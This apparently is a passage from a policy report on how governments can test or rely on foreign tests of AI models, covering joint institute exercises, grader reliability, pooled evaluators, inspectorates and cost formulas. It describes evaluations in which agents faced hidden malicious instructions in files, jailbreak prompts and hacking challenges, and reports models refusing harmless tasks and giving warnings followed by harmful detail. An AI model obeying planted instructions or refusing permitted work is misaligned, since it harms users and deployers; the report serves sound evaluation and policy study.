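| Somebody checks the assessors | Laboratory inspections; the WHO's reviews of regulators | No |
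| The product abroad is the one the assessor tested | Chemicals and medicines; a certified version of a firewall | Yes for downloaded open-weight models, seldom for hosted ones |
| The relying state can read the evidence | WHO procedures | Sometimes: Britain publishes much of its work, but the United States stopped in June 2026 |
| The relying state can refuse or suspend | The 737 MAX groundings | Yes in principle, if domestic law gives someone the power |
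| News of faults travels quickly | Emergency notices in aviation | Rarely: Australia waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach |
| The relying state employs people who can question the result | EASA after 2019 | In a few countries |

The lack of a standard delays much of the other work needed for mutual recognition, because nobody can inspect a laboratory without rules to inspect it against. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, accepts that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. It also says that repeating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts. These are often difficult to get. The Forum's members control the models and many of the records, so they could remove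 part of this obstacle themselves.

Automatic recognition of certificates for frontier models would be premature. Ministries can already accept foreign test data in some cases, mainly for open-weight models. A ministry can download the same file that a foreign institute tested, compare digital fingerprints to confirm that the files are identical, and rerun a sample of the tasks if the institute has released them. For a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the ministry has to take the developer's word that the version on sale is the one the institute tested.

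## Joint testing and shared institutions

Governments that test a model together can see how each result came about, so they take less on trust than a ministry that receives a finished certificate. The Network's members published results from joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The members mainly wanted to improve their methods, and the most useful results concern what goes wrong when several institutes try to measure the same thing.

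### One model, three scores

In autumn 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose benchmarks that strong models had nearly saturated, because they wanted to compare procedures, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage of text, and because the passage does not answer all of them, it catches models that make answers up. The scores, in per cent, were:

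| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, reasoning before the answer |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams swapped code and records and found that the gap came from differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in the token limits they had set. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

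On SQuAD 2.0, the American institute's score was 9.4 points higher than the British one because the Americans had put more work into their prompt, not because anyone had made a mistake. The gap was more than 20 times the margin of error that either institute reported. A ministry that received only one of these scores, even with its margin of error, could not have told how much the score depended on the prompt.

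The American institute also ran an exam-style test in 14 languages. The model did far better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the testers had given it worked examples only in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help, and they built the next exercise around them.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led that exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Britain ran a strand on cybersecurity, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the strand on languages. Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, intellectual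 property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, though only part of the set for some languages. A language model and people who knew the language both graded the answers.

On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, by no more than about 10 to 15 per cent. Results were worst for jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm. On privacy, however, English scored about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

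The automated grader disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. In these cases, the model had usually given a warning followed by harmful information. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what kind of hair the test needs. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human reviewer rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test.

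Canada's institute handled the Cantonese answers and found that some prompts lost their point in another country. Translating a prompt does not account for differences in national law. For example, one prompt treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a work under copyright. Canadian protection had ended in 2016, so a model that helped to copy the poem there would have done nothing wrong. In Britain, where copyright lasts 70 years after the author's death, the same help would be a problem until the end of 2035.

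### Agents

In the July 2025 exercise, members tested models as agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools so that no real money or data moved. Some tasks were openly criminal. In others, testers hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent had to read, or left the request so vague that a careless agent might send private data to the wrong person.

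The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 per cent. These figures mix safety with competence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. The sample was also small, with 156 tasks and a single run, so the larger model's average pass rate of 46 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. The two models' combined pass rate in English, about 40 per cent, was therefore not clearly higher than their overall rate of roughly 35 per cent.

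Two language models graded the agents' behaviour, and people checked the grades. Depending on the language, the better grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the weaker one on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. People passed roughly 35 per cent of all runs, so a grader that failed every run would have disagreed with them about 35 per cent of the time. The weaker grader did no better than that in its worst language. The graders were also too lenient in most languages, so an institute that relied on them alone in Kiswahili would probably have passed agents that Kenyan reviewers failed.

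Kiswahili had not been among the problem languages in the earlier exercise, where the grader disagreed with people on no more than 5 per cent of answers. The grader's reliability with chat answers is therefore weak evidence of its reliability with agents, and institutes have to check it again for each kind of test. The check need not take long, since a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each of the 312 Kiswahili runs across the two agents would finish in 52 hours.

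In the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on 119 hacking challenges from two benchmarks. The United States did not take part, but the others used its software for one of the benchmarks. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than rewording the prompt or removing a single tool. The testers also found that ten attempts at each task gave little more certainty than five, which could halve the cost of such tests.

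An average over attempts can still mislead, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it solves the task at least once in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 per cent chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts. The two measures also differed in practice. On one benchmark, a model solved about half of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others.

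The strand's advice about tokens is already out of date. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped either model, and success levelled off before 1 million. In AISI's later work, described above, newer models kept improving up to 50 million. An institute that set its token limit by the 2025 result would now underestimate what those models can do.

Regulators can do little with the scores themselves because they cannot tell which model needs fixing. Vij and colleagues name their two models but do not say which one got which results, and Seah and colleagues do not name theirs.

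### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues asked in November 2026 how much control the participants in such projects have. They distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, the control of computing power, data, funding and access to models. Design authority has two levels, content and framework. In the 2025 agent exercise, Kenya had a say over content because it wrote ten tasks on fraud, but Singapore set the framework by deciding how to score them.

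Adan and colleagues sorted twelve African projects and the Network's institutes into four arrangements:

- In *extractive collaboration*, outsiders control the infrastructure and most or all of the design. Four African projects fit, including Kenya's part in both 2025 exercises.
- In *dependent innovation*, Africans design the work but lack infrastructure of their own. Five projects fit. One is Uhura, whose African designers translated two benchmarks into six languages and tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI.
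- In *constrained independence*, Africans design the work and control at least part of the infrastructure. Three projects fit. One is SAfriSenti, for which South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages with volunteers, their own computers and paid cloud services.
- In *execution without design*, an institute runs tests that others designed, as the EU's AI Office did in the agent exercise. No African project fits.

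Projects that had only design authority reached partial independence at most. Only SAfriSenti and Sunbird AI, the Ugandan speech-recognition group, were rated high for independence, and both also controlled their infrastructure.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result is partly built into their definitions. They rate independence as partial, and no higher, if a team controls design and publication but somebody else could withdraw its infrastructure. The ratings also depend on how they treat funding. They count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, but not a company's credits. Had they treated grants like credits, Sunbird would have dropped to partial and SAfriSenti would have been the only project rated high. The study does establish that African evaluators seldom controlled their own infrastructure in the cases it covers, but these are few and include only projects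 with enough public documents.

For the Network, they recorded each institute's role in each exercise. Singapore and Britain had a documented role in all three, and the other eight institutes in two. The table counts the exercises in which each institute ran models, designed new parts or led:

| Institute | Ran models | Designed new parts, or led | Led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
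| Australia | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| France | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EU AI Office | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Canada is at the bottom of the table despite its high income, so national income does not decide who runs the models. Canada's staff translated, annotated and wrote up Cantonese and Farsi and helped to analyse the hacking attempts. Kenya's staff did much the same for Kiswahili, but also wrote new tasks. Income may still matter in a way that is not visible in the table, because Canada could buy computing power if it wanted a larger role, while Kenya might struggle to. The documents do not record whether either country chose its part.

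Sources differ on who led the agent exercise. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a leader alongside Britain and Singapore. Seah and colleagues name only Britain and Singapore, and Adan and colleagues record Japan as a contributor.

Adan and colleagues rate Kenya's independence in the language exercise as nil, partly because they found no documented right to repeat the tests. That seems too harsh. Both models were open-weight, and Singapore published the prompts and the software, so Kenya's institute could have rerun the tests without permission. For the agent exercise, it would have needed a commercial account for the closed model. Even at $10 a run, AISI's average cost for a much longer cyber task, the 312 Kiswahili runs would have cost about $3,100. The organisers could have given Kenyan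 staff practice in running models for very little money.

The study recommends that each participant lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including its scoring, and get models and computing power directly, on written terms that last several years. Participants should also be free to publish separately and keep the tools. The drawback is that results may be less consistent. Three of the world's best institutes got three different scores for one model when each ran its own tests. The language exercise suggests a compromise, in which Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia then repeated the Japanese and Mandarin ones to see whether a different computing environment changed the results. Kenya could repeat the Kiswahili tests in the same way.

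### Guidance instead of joint tests

Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025. The Network has since concentrated on written advice. Its members completed their first common guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI, the guidance covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings, elicitation, record-keeping and debugging, and the members intend to address agents next. The pilot's three teams might have avoided the dispute over token limits if they had agreed on such rules beforehand.

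Written advice reaches more people than a joint exercise, including private evaluators and governments outside the Network, but reading about elicitation is not enough to learn it. The guidance also builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions. Other members presumably advocate for their own countries' interests too, but few have their own draft standard to start from.

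### One evaluator for 27 countries

The European Union has gone furthest in sharing an evaluator. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models for all 27 members and can demand access and impose fines. Dias lists $51 million for the Office, which is less than $2 million per member state, about what India initially set aside on its own.

The arrangement helps small members most. For example, if Malta's authority is investigating a hiring tool built on an American model and cannot get the information it needs from the developer, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75 of the AI Act. The Office can enforce access and must pass on whatever information it considers relevant within 30 days. National authorities can also call on a scientific panel of independent experts, though they may have to pay for it.

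The Office does some of its own testing, and it was one of three members that ran the cyber tests in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). It buys other skills, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help worth about €9 million. Five of the six parts each covered one kind of systemic risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social harm. The sixth was for software to test agents. METR's contract on loss of control, mentioned above, is an example of this outside help. Governments elsewhere could hire in the same way, and Australia drew on five research groups and companies for the agent exercise. But some of the best contractors depend on developers for access to models, so a government that hires them still depends on developers too.

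Governments that share a single evaluator also share its mistakes. If the Office misses a fault, all 27 governments miss it, which is a correlation of 1 in the terms used earlier. France has kept its own institute, which provides some protection, but most members have nothing comparable.

### Southeast Asia and Africa

Other regions would find it hard to copy the EU, whose members already shared a market, a court and a budget when they created the AI Office. In Southeast Asia, ASEAN leaders backed a regional AI safety network in October 2025, at Malaysia's initiative. But ASEAN works by consensus and has no regulator that could order a developer to hand over a model. Singapore has the region's only institute in the international Network.

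Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the Grok chatbot a day apart, and each then had to judge X's promises for itself. A regional laboratory could have checked the new safeguards for both countries. It would still have needed separate tests in Malay and Indonesian, even though the languages are closely related. In the 2025 exercise, models answering in Malay sometimes drifted into similar languages, and the Network tested no other Southeast Asian language.

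The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy, whose programme runs to 2030, leaves most of the work to national governments. The Union's experience with medicines suggests that a central body for AI would take a long time to set up. It adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, which came into force in 2021, and the agency got its first director-general in 2025.

In 2013 the medicines regulators of four southern African countries, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, began to assess applications together under the name ZaZiBoNa. One country writes the first assessment of a medicine, another reviews it, and the group discusses the result before each regulator makes its own decision. Other countries in the region have since joined. The arrangement needs no new headquarters, and it gives every member's staff practice in assessing medicines.

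AI regulators could divide testing by language. Kenya might test in Kiswahili for Tanzania and Uganda, and Nigeria in Hausa for Niger. The earlier cost formula assumed that each state pays for its own local work, L, but neighbours that share a language can split part of it. If L is $3 million a year, half of it goes on language testing, and five states share that half equally, each saves $1.2 million a year. Each state would still have to check compliance with its own laws.

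### An international inspectorate

Some people want one international body to check AI systems on behalf of all countries. In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with strong hacking skills. It would also keep a register of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). The scientists want the register to become public eventually. Australia might have learned of the Medicare breach sooner from such a register, but only if OpenAI had reported it, which no law required.

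The UN's global scientific panel on AI, which has 40 researchers, published its first assessment in July 2026. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the Network's institutes to the panel. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI and co-led a session at the UN's talks in Geneva, so she has a stake in the process. The panel reviews existing research and does not test models, but it could help spread the institutes' results to 193 countries, most of which have no institute.

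Advocates of an inspectorate often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. States declare what they hold, and inspectors measure it and compare the books with the stock. The material that they cannot account for is:

(opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

An AI agency could keep similar accounts for chips. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and the operator's records account for 6.5 million. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the missing 0.7 million chip-hours amount to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold in South Korea's law. Inspectors could conclude, without seeing any model, that nobody had secretly trained one above that threshold there during the month, but they would not learn what the declared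 models can do.

The IAEA's history also shows how such a system can fail. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and in 1997 the agency's members agreed on a protocol that allows wider access. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. If the United States and China had the same privilege in AI, inspectors would miss almost every frontier model.

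The monitoring system for the nuclear test ban may be a better guide for states without laboratories. More than 300 stations around the world monitor for explosions and send their data to Vienna for analysis. Every signatory to the treaty can receive both the data and the analysis, and decides for itself what happened. The system detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, even though the treaty has never come into force. It costs about $130 million a year, and countries pay according to their means, so a country with a 0.1 per cent share pays about $130,000. An equal share in the ten-member testing pool described earlier would cost about fifty times as much.

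A shared laboratory could test open-weight models and products on public sale without the developer's help. It could not do the same for a model inside a company's data centre, which gives off no signal like the seismic waves from a nuclear explosion, which can be detected without the responsible government's cooperation. The laboratory could send every member the complete test records as well as the scores, so that a ministry with two analysts could look for the problems that matter in its own country.

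### What the verification proposals offer smaller states

Three reports from 2025 examine how governments could check compliance with an international agreement on AI. An Oxford team that included Robert Trager, a co-author of Adan's study, argued that the political prospects of an agreement may depend on whether states can tell if others are complying, and considered several possible agreements with that in mind. This gives small states a reason to push for rules that inspectors could check.

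*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it, and the researchers warn that governments could abuse it.

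A state without satellites or spies can most easily take part in the methods that rely on people. It can protect a whistleblower who leaves a foreign laboratory and second staff to an international inspection team. Several weak methods can also be fairly strong in combination. If three independent methods each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

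Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, if nobody has built a tamper-proof monitor for chips, inspectors can visit the data centre. Visits need less engineering but more political will, since a government or company has to let the inspectors in. Countries that host large data centres can make inspection a condition of a building permit or grid connection. Most poor countries host none, and would depend on what an agency's inspectors told them.

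All three reports focus on what happens while companies and governments build and deploy models on a large scale. An agency like those they describe might assure Kenya's central bank that a developer had tested its model before release, but not that the model was safe to use in Kiswahili.

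## Choosing between building, relying and leaving the law unenforced

Outside the European Union, no shared institution can yet check an AI system for a ministry with a law to apply this year. The ministry has to build its own testing, rely on foreign results or leave the law unenforced, and it can choose differently for each kind of risk.

### Comparing the three options

Let p be the chance that, over a year, an AI model in use in the country has a fault that the law forbids, and H the harm if nobody catches it in time. Let s be the chance that an assessment catches the fault early enough to prevent the harm, written s_own for the state's own tests and s_foreign for tests abroad. C is the yearly cost of the state's own testing, and c the cost of checking foreign results before using them. Finally, w is the chance that somebody withholds the foreign results. Adding the money spent to the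 expected harm gives the cost of each option:

- Building: C + p(1 − s_own)H
- Relying: c + p(1 − s_foreign(1 − w))H
- Doing nothing: pH

The figures below are illustrative. In every row p is 0.1, w is 0.1 and c is $1 million. The two capability rows use the $26 million testing programme costed earlier, with s_own at 0.8 and s_foreign at 0.7. The last row covers a question of local law, such as whether a lending tool discriminates by caste. Foreign testers seldom test for this, so s_foreign is only 0.1, but a small local test costs $3 million and has an s_own of 0.6.

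| Question | Harm if missed | Building | Relying | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | $200m | $30m | $8.4m | $20m |
| Dangerous capability | $2bn | $66m | $75m | $200m |
| Local law | $200m | $11m | $19.2m | $20m |

The state's own tests would miss the $200 million capability fault 20 per cent of the time, leaving $4 million of expected harm on top of the $26 million budget. Foreign results would catch it 63 per cent of the time, after allowing for withholding, and leave $7.4 million of expected harm. The national laboratory would catch the fault more often, but it costs so much that the country would be better off leaving the law unenforced.

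Building is cheaper than relying when:

C − c < pH[s_own − s_foreign(1 − w)]

For dangerous capabilities, that happens once H passes about $1.5 billion. For questions of local law, the small test is the best choice at $200 million, and it is better than doing nothing once H passes $50 million. A government can also be right to leave a rule unenforced. If a breach of a labelling rule would do only $10 million of harm, the expected loss is $1 million a year, so an assessment that costs $1 million or more cannot be worth it.

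### How easily the answers change

For the $2 billion fault, building is cheaper whenever w is above about 4 per cent, and evidence from 2026 suggests that w is higher than that. The American institute published no assessments from June until at least November, so for a ministry that depended on its public reports, w was 1. Britain's institute lost early access to new models for 17 days or more, and other countries cannot use results from tests it did not run. Governments are also most likely to withhold results about the most dangerous models, which are the results a relying state most needs.

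But a national laboratory can lose access to models too, and the formula for building leaves this out. If the developer refuses to supply the model with probability v, s_own becomes s_own(1 − v). For the $2 billion fault, building stops being cheaper than relying once v passes about 6 per cent. Even Britain had to wait for one model, and a new laboratory in Santiago or Nairobi would probably find access harder to get. A state planning a new laboratory should therefore secure access before it pays for a frontier laboratory, or limit the laboratory to open-weight models.

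Testing is also worth less if nobody can act on the result, because s counts only faults caught in time to prevent harm. If the authorities can act on only half of what the testers find, building costs $17 million for the local-law question, while relying costs $20.1 million, slightly more than doing nothing. Giving the authorities a legal power to suspend products could therefore be a better use of money than hiring more testers.

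Two other assumptions favour the cheaper options. The table includes only one possible fault, although the $26 million programme would test 12 models a year. If each of the 12 had its own 10 per cent chance of a fault causing $200 million of harm, building would cost $74 million and relying $89.8 million. The formulas also use the same p for every option, although companies may take less care if they know nobody is checking. If p doubled in an unchecked market, doing nothing about the $200 million capability fault would cost $40 million, more than building.

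### What the calculation leaves out

The formulas include only harm and money. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that verification can also bring bargaining power. It assumes that outsiders will never see clearly inside advanced AI systems, so authority passes to whoever runs the audits and certification schemes. Since the United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's claims, a technically capable middle power could do it for them. Britain's experience gives this only limited support, since its institute's reputation did not stop the White House from interrupting its access. The argument also applies only to states that are already technically capable.

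The formulas cover a single year, so they leave out learning. A new institute will not start with an s_own of 0.8. If it catches only half of the $2 billion faults in its first year, building costs $126 million, or $51 million more than relying. Once it reaches 0.8, building saves $9 million a year compared with relying, so recovering the first year's loss takes nearly six years. A state that always relies on others avoids that loss but may never learn enough to question the results it receives.

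Prestige matters to ministers as well. After the British institute tested Claude Mythos in April, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that many countries were "extremely interested in working with us", according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Such attention can help an institute recruit staff, but it can also tempt a government to pay for frontier tests that make headlines when a small test of lending software would protect more of its citizens.

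H also leaves out harm in other countries. If ten states each face $200 million of harm from the same fault, relying on foreign assessments is the cheapest option for each of them, but together they face $2 billion, enough to justify a laboratory that no single state has a reason to pay for.

### Governing use instead of development

*How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, by Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes the most direct case against spending on frontier oversight. Leicht argues that middle powers cannot influence how American and Chinese companies develop their models and should stop trying. A developer that finds a foreign rule burdensome can ask Washington to retaliate. European privacy law spread abroad while few senior politicians were paying attention, he says, and AI is now too prominent for that to happen again. He also thinks that a government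 uses up scarce bargaining power on frontier rules that mostly benefit other countries.

Leicht treats a condition of market entry as a rule on development if a company must change its model to meet it, so his objection covers much of what a national testing law would do. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people use AI and on defences against misuse. He argues that criminals will find rich populations attractive targets, especially where governments are slow to protect them.

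In terms of the formulas, he claims that s is low for any fault that only the developer can repair, however good the testers are, while a state can reduce H without anyone's permission. Suppose that better defences would halve the harm from the $2 billion fault. A state that relied on foreign tests and bought those defences would pay $38 million plus their price, which is cheaper than building a laboratory if the defences cost less than $28 million a year. His advice also suits the local-law question, where the state can regulate the bank or employer that uses the system.

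Defences still depend on evidence about frontier models. A health ministry deciding whether to replace its old hospital computers needs to know how well current models can break into them, and the British tests showed that this can change completely between June and September. A state that follows Leicht's advice still needs results from somebody else's frontier laboratory, even though it does not need its own.

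Schwab and colleagues took up Leicht's argument because nobody had compared it with the laws that middle powers have passed. Their mapping suggests that most legislatures already follow his advice, perhaps without meaning to, since the binding duties they impose fall mainly on companies that use or sell AI systems. But Schwab and colleagues reject the idea that little else is possible, arguing that states can close gaps in their own laws, such as bans with no means of detecting a breach, before governments agree on which capabilities to prohibit. Closing those gaps would raise s for local questions at little cost.

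*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that wins it will depend on more AI systems in more important places, which will raise H and therefore the value of being able to check those systems.

### Acting together

Chatham House, the London think tank, takes from earlier cyber crises the lesson that middle powers are stronger together. The calculation supports this most strongly for large harms. If N states share the $26 million programme and each spends $1 million on checking the results, a member's cost is:

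26/N + 1 + p(1 − s_own)H

in millions of dollars. For the $2 billion fault, two states would pay $54 million each and ten would pay $43.6 million each, against $66 million for building alone and $75 million for relying. For the $200 million fault, a pool needs at least eight members before it is cheaper than relying, and even ten members save only $0.8 million each. These sums assume that developers will give the pool the models. A pool might find that easier than a single small state would, because its members could threaten to close a larger market.

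In a March report, Chatham House (2026) is much less hopeful about cooperation. It says the political economy of AI makes global coordination "close to impossible", because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are struggling with a growing gap in capacity. It advises governments and companies to prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use it to reach an agreement. Schwab and colleagues conclude from the same report that cooperation after a crisis would succeed only where it could build on existing institutions.

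The two positions are compatible, because a testing pool does not need every country to join, or even the United States and China. For the largest harms, a pool of two countries is already better than each building alone. Waiting for a crisis would also be a mistake if a pool takes years to train its staff, because the laboratory would not be ready even though the crisis might create the political will for it.

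Some countries have taken a first step towards a coalition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes an autumn statement in which 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, though it acknowledges that the statement is only a call to action. Norway and Finland led it, and Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories, but Britain did not sign. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has instead committed Britain to leading work on a global agreement, and Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Without Britain, a pool would have no member that had routinely tested closed frontier models before release.

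Smaller groups may be more practical. In April, according to Reuters, Kendall said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. If those four shared the programme equally, each would pay $47.5 million for the $2 billion fault. That is only $3.9 million more than in a group of ten, and far fewer governments would have to agree. Brookings, an American think tank, proposes a similar division of labour for AI in general, called modular sovereignty, in which middle powers would pool whatever needs scale but keep control over how they apply and deploy it. For verification, countries would share capability tests but each would check compliance itself.

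### Building locally, and controlling what is built

Dias advises developing countries to build up assessment in stages. A government begins with a national survey of AI risks, then matches each risk to a method, trains people, sets criteria and seeks foreign partners. If testing a system is too difficult, the government can start by checking the company's procedures and the assessors' professional qualifications.

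This is sound advice for local law, as long as each stage reduces expected harm by more than it costs. Suppose a check of procedures costs $1 million a year and catches 30 per cent of the breaches in the local-law row. Its total cost is then $15 million, compared with $19.2 million for relying on foreign tests. Replacing it with the $3 million test costs another $2 million and prevents another $6 million of harm, so the government should do that when it can. Checking procedures will do little to reduce the risks from frontier capabilities, because a developer can follow all its written procedures and still not know what its model can do.

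The organisation Tattle Civic Tech provides an example of a local stage. According to Dias, it brought together native Hindi speakers, among them social workers, journalists and people affected by abuse, to adapt existing safety tests on hate speech and sex-related crimes. They produced more than a thousand prompts, and people reviewed and translated all of them. An Indian regulator could use such prompts to test every chatbot sold in the country. Dias also warns that setting professional standards too high at first could put local assessors without internationally recognised credentials out of business.

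Adan and colleagues argue that a state can gain staff, tests and computing credits and still be unable to decide anything. They call this a "control gap" and say that more resources on the same terms would not close it. Judging by the public record, Kenya's part in the 2025 agent exercise did not fully meet any of the five conditions they recommend for joint exercises.

The formulas can put a rough value on two kinds of control. A guarantee that nobody will withhold results reduces w to zero, which is worth:

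p × s_foreign × w × H

Guaranteed delivery is worth $14 million a year for the $2 billion capability fault and $1.4 million for the $200 million one, but only $0.2 million for the local-law question, because the foreign tests provide so little information about it. The right to choose the questions is worth most for the local-law question. If a state could get a foreign or joint laboratory to test for its own concerns, and s_foreign rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the cost of relying on foreign assessments for that question would fall from $19.2 million to $12 million. The $7.2 million saving is 36 times the value of guaranteed delivery for that question.

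A small state in a joint exercise should therefore bargain hardest over what the exercise tests in that state's languages and under its laws. Guaranteed access matters more to states that depend on others for warnings about weapons or cyberattacks. Adan and colleagues want both, and several years of funding, because all twelve African projects they studied ran on time-limited resources.

### Sovereign capability

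Other writers think middle powers need more than testers. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that foreign governments reacted to the American block on Anthropic's Fable model mainly with alarm that Washington had a "kill switch". It says the episode strengthened the case for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop or control for itself.

Leicht now makes the most expensive proposal. In an interview with Tom Reed, he says that a group of allied democracies should build its own frontier models, which Reed says would cost about $500 billion over four years. This goes further than Leicht's earlier advice to concentrate on deployment, though he had already allowed that middle powers might influence development again if they became strong enough. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* also proposes that several countries,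 which it calls "bridge powers", develop advanced AI together. They would share data and early training runs and bet on areas where they need not match the leaders' scale. It identifies an opportunity in reliable AI for high-value industries, whose customers need confidence in their tools.

Building frontier models is very poor value as a way to enforce a law. The group would spend $125 billion a year, enough to fund about 4,800 of the $26 million testing programmes. Its members would be sure of access to their own models, but their citizens would probably keep using American and Chinese models too, which regulators would still have to check. Governments that had invested so much in a developer would also have a reason to regulate it leniently.

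Advocates of these projects mostly want to solve a different problem. Reed asks whether a country without access to frontier AI could still be sovereign once it becomes a basic input to the economy. The formulas can't be used to answer that, because they include the harm from faulty models but not the loss from having no model. Forethought, a research group, suggests a cheaper way to get access, in which middle powers use their economic leverage to insist on buying American AI on equal terms. If they have that leverage, they could ask for test access in the same negotiations.

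Cavanaugh and Camilleri's idea of "sovereign assurance" is more relevant to checking compliance. They propose that Britain require that domestic firms assess AI used in critical national infrastructure. The AI Security Institute would help to set the requirements, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. The proposal fits the calculation well because an attack on the power grid has a very large H and the details of the grid are local. Britain can do this partly because it already has an assessment industry, and the government has set up an £11 million fund to develop new methods. A country with only three qualified assessors would have too few to certify selectively.

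### What states have done

Few governments have picked a single option. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sorts their strategies for AI in general into specialising, aligning with a superpower, sharing with other states and hedging among suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has aligned with the United States by joining Stargate, an American data-centre project, in return for access to advanced models. EU countries share supercomputers, research programmes and an AI law. Japan hedges by using American chips, cloud services and frontier models while investing in Japanese-language models for government.

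An aligned state might expect a low w, but the American directive of June 2026 made no exception for partners. Chatham House advises aligned countries to keep enough technical staff to monitor and evaluate foreign systems, in case the terms get worse. A hedging state can switch suppliers if one withholds evidence, but it has more systems to check. Open-weight models make hedging cheaper.

The mix of approaches is clearer in verification itself. Britain builds its own capability tests, accepts foreign certificates for IT security and leaves most AI products to its existing regulators. France has its own institute and also relies on the EU's AI Office. These choices broadly fit a comparison of costs and benefits, since both countries could lose a great deal from an attack on their infrastructure and can spread the cost of testing over large economies.

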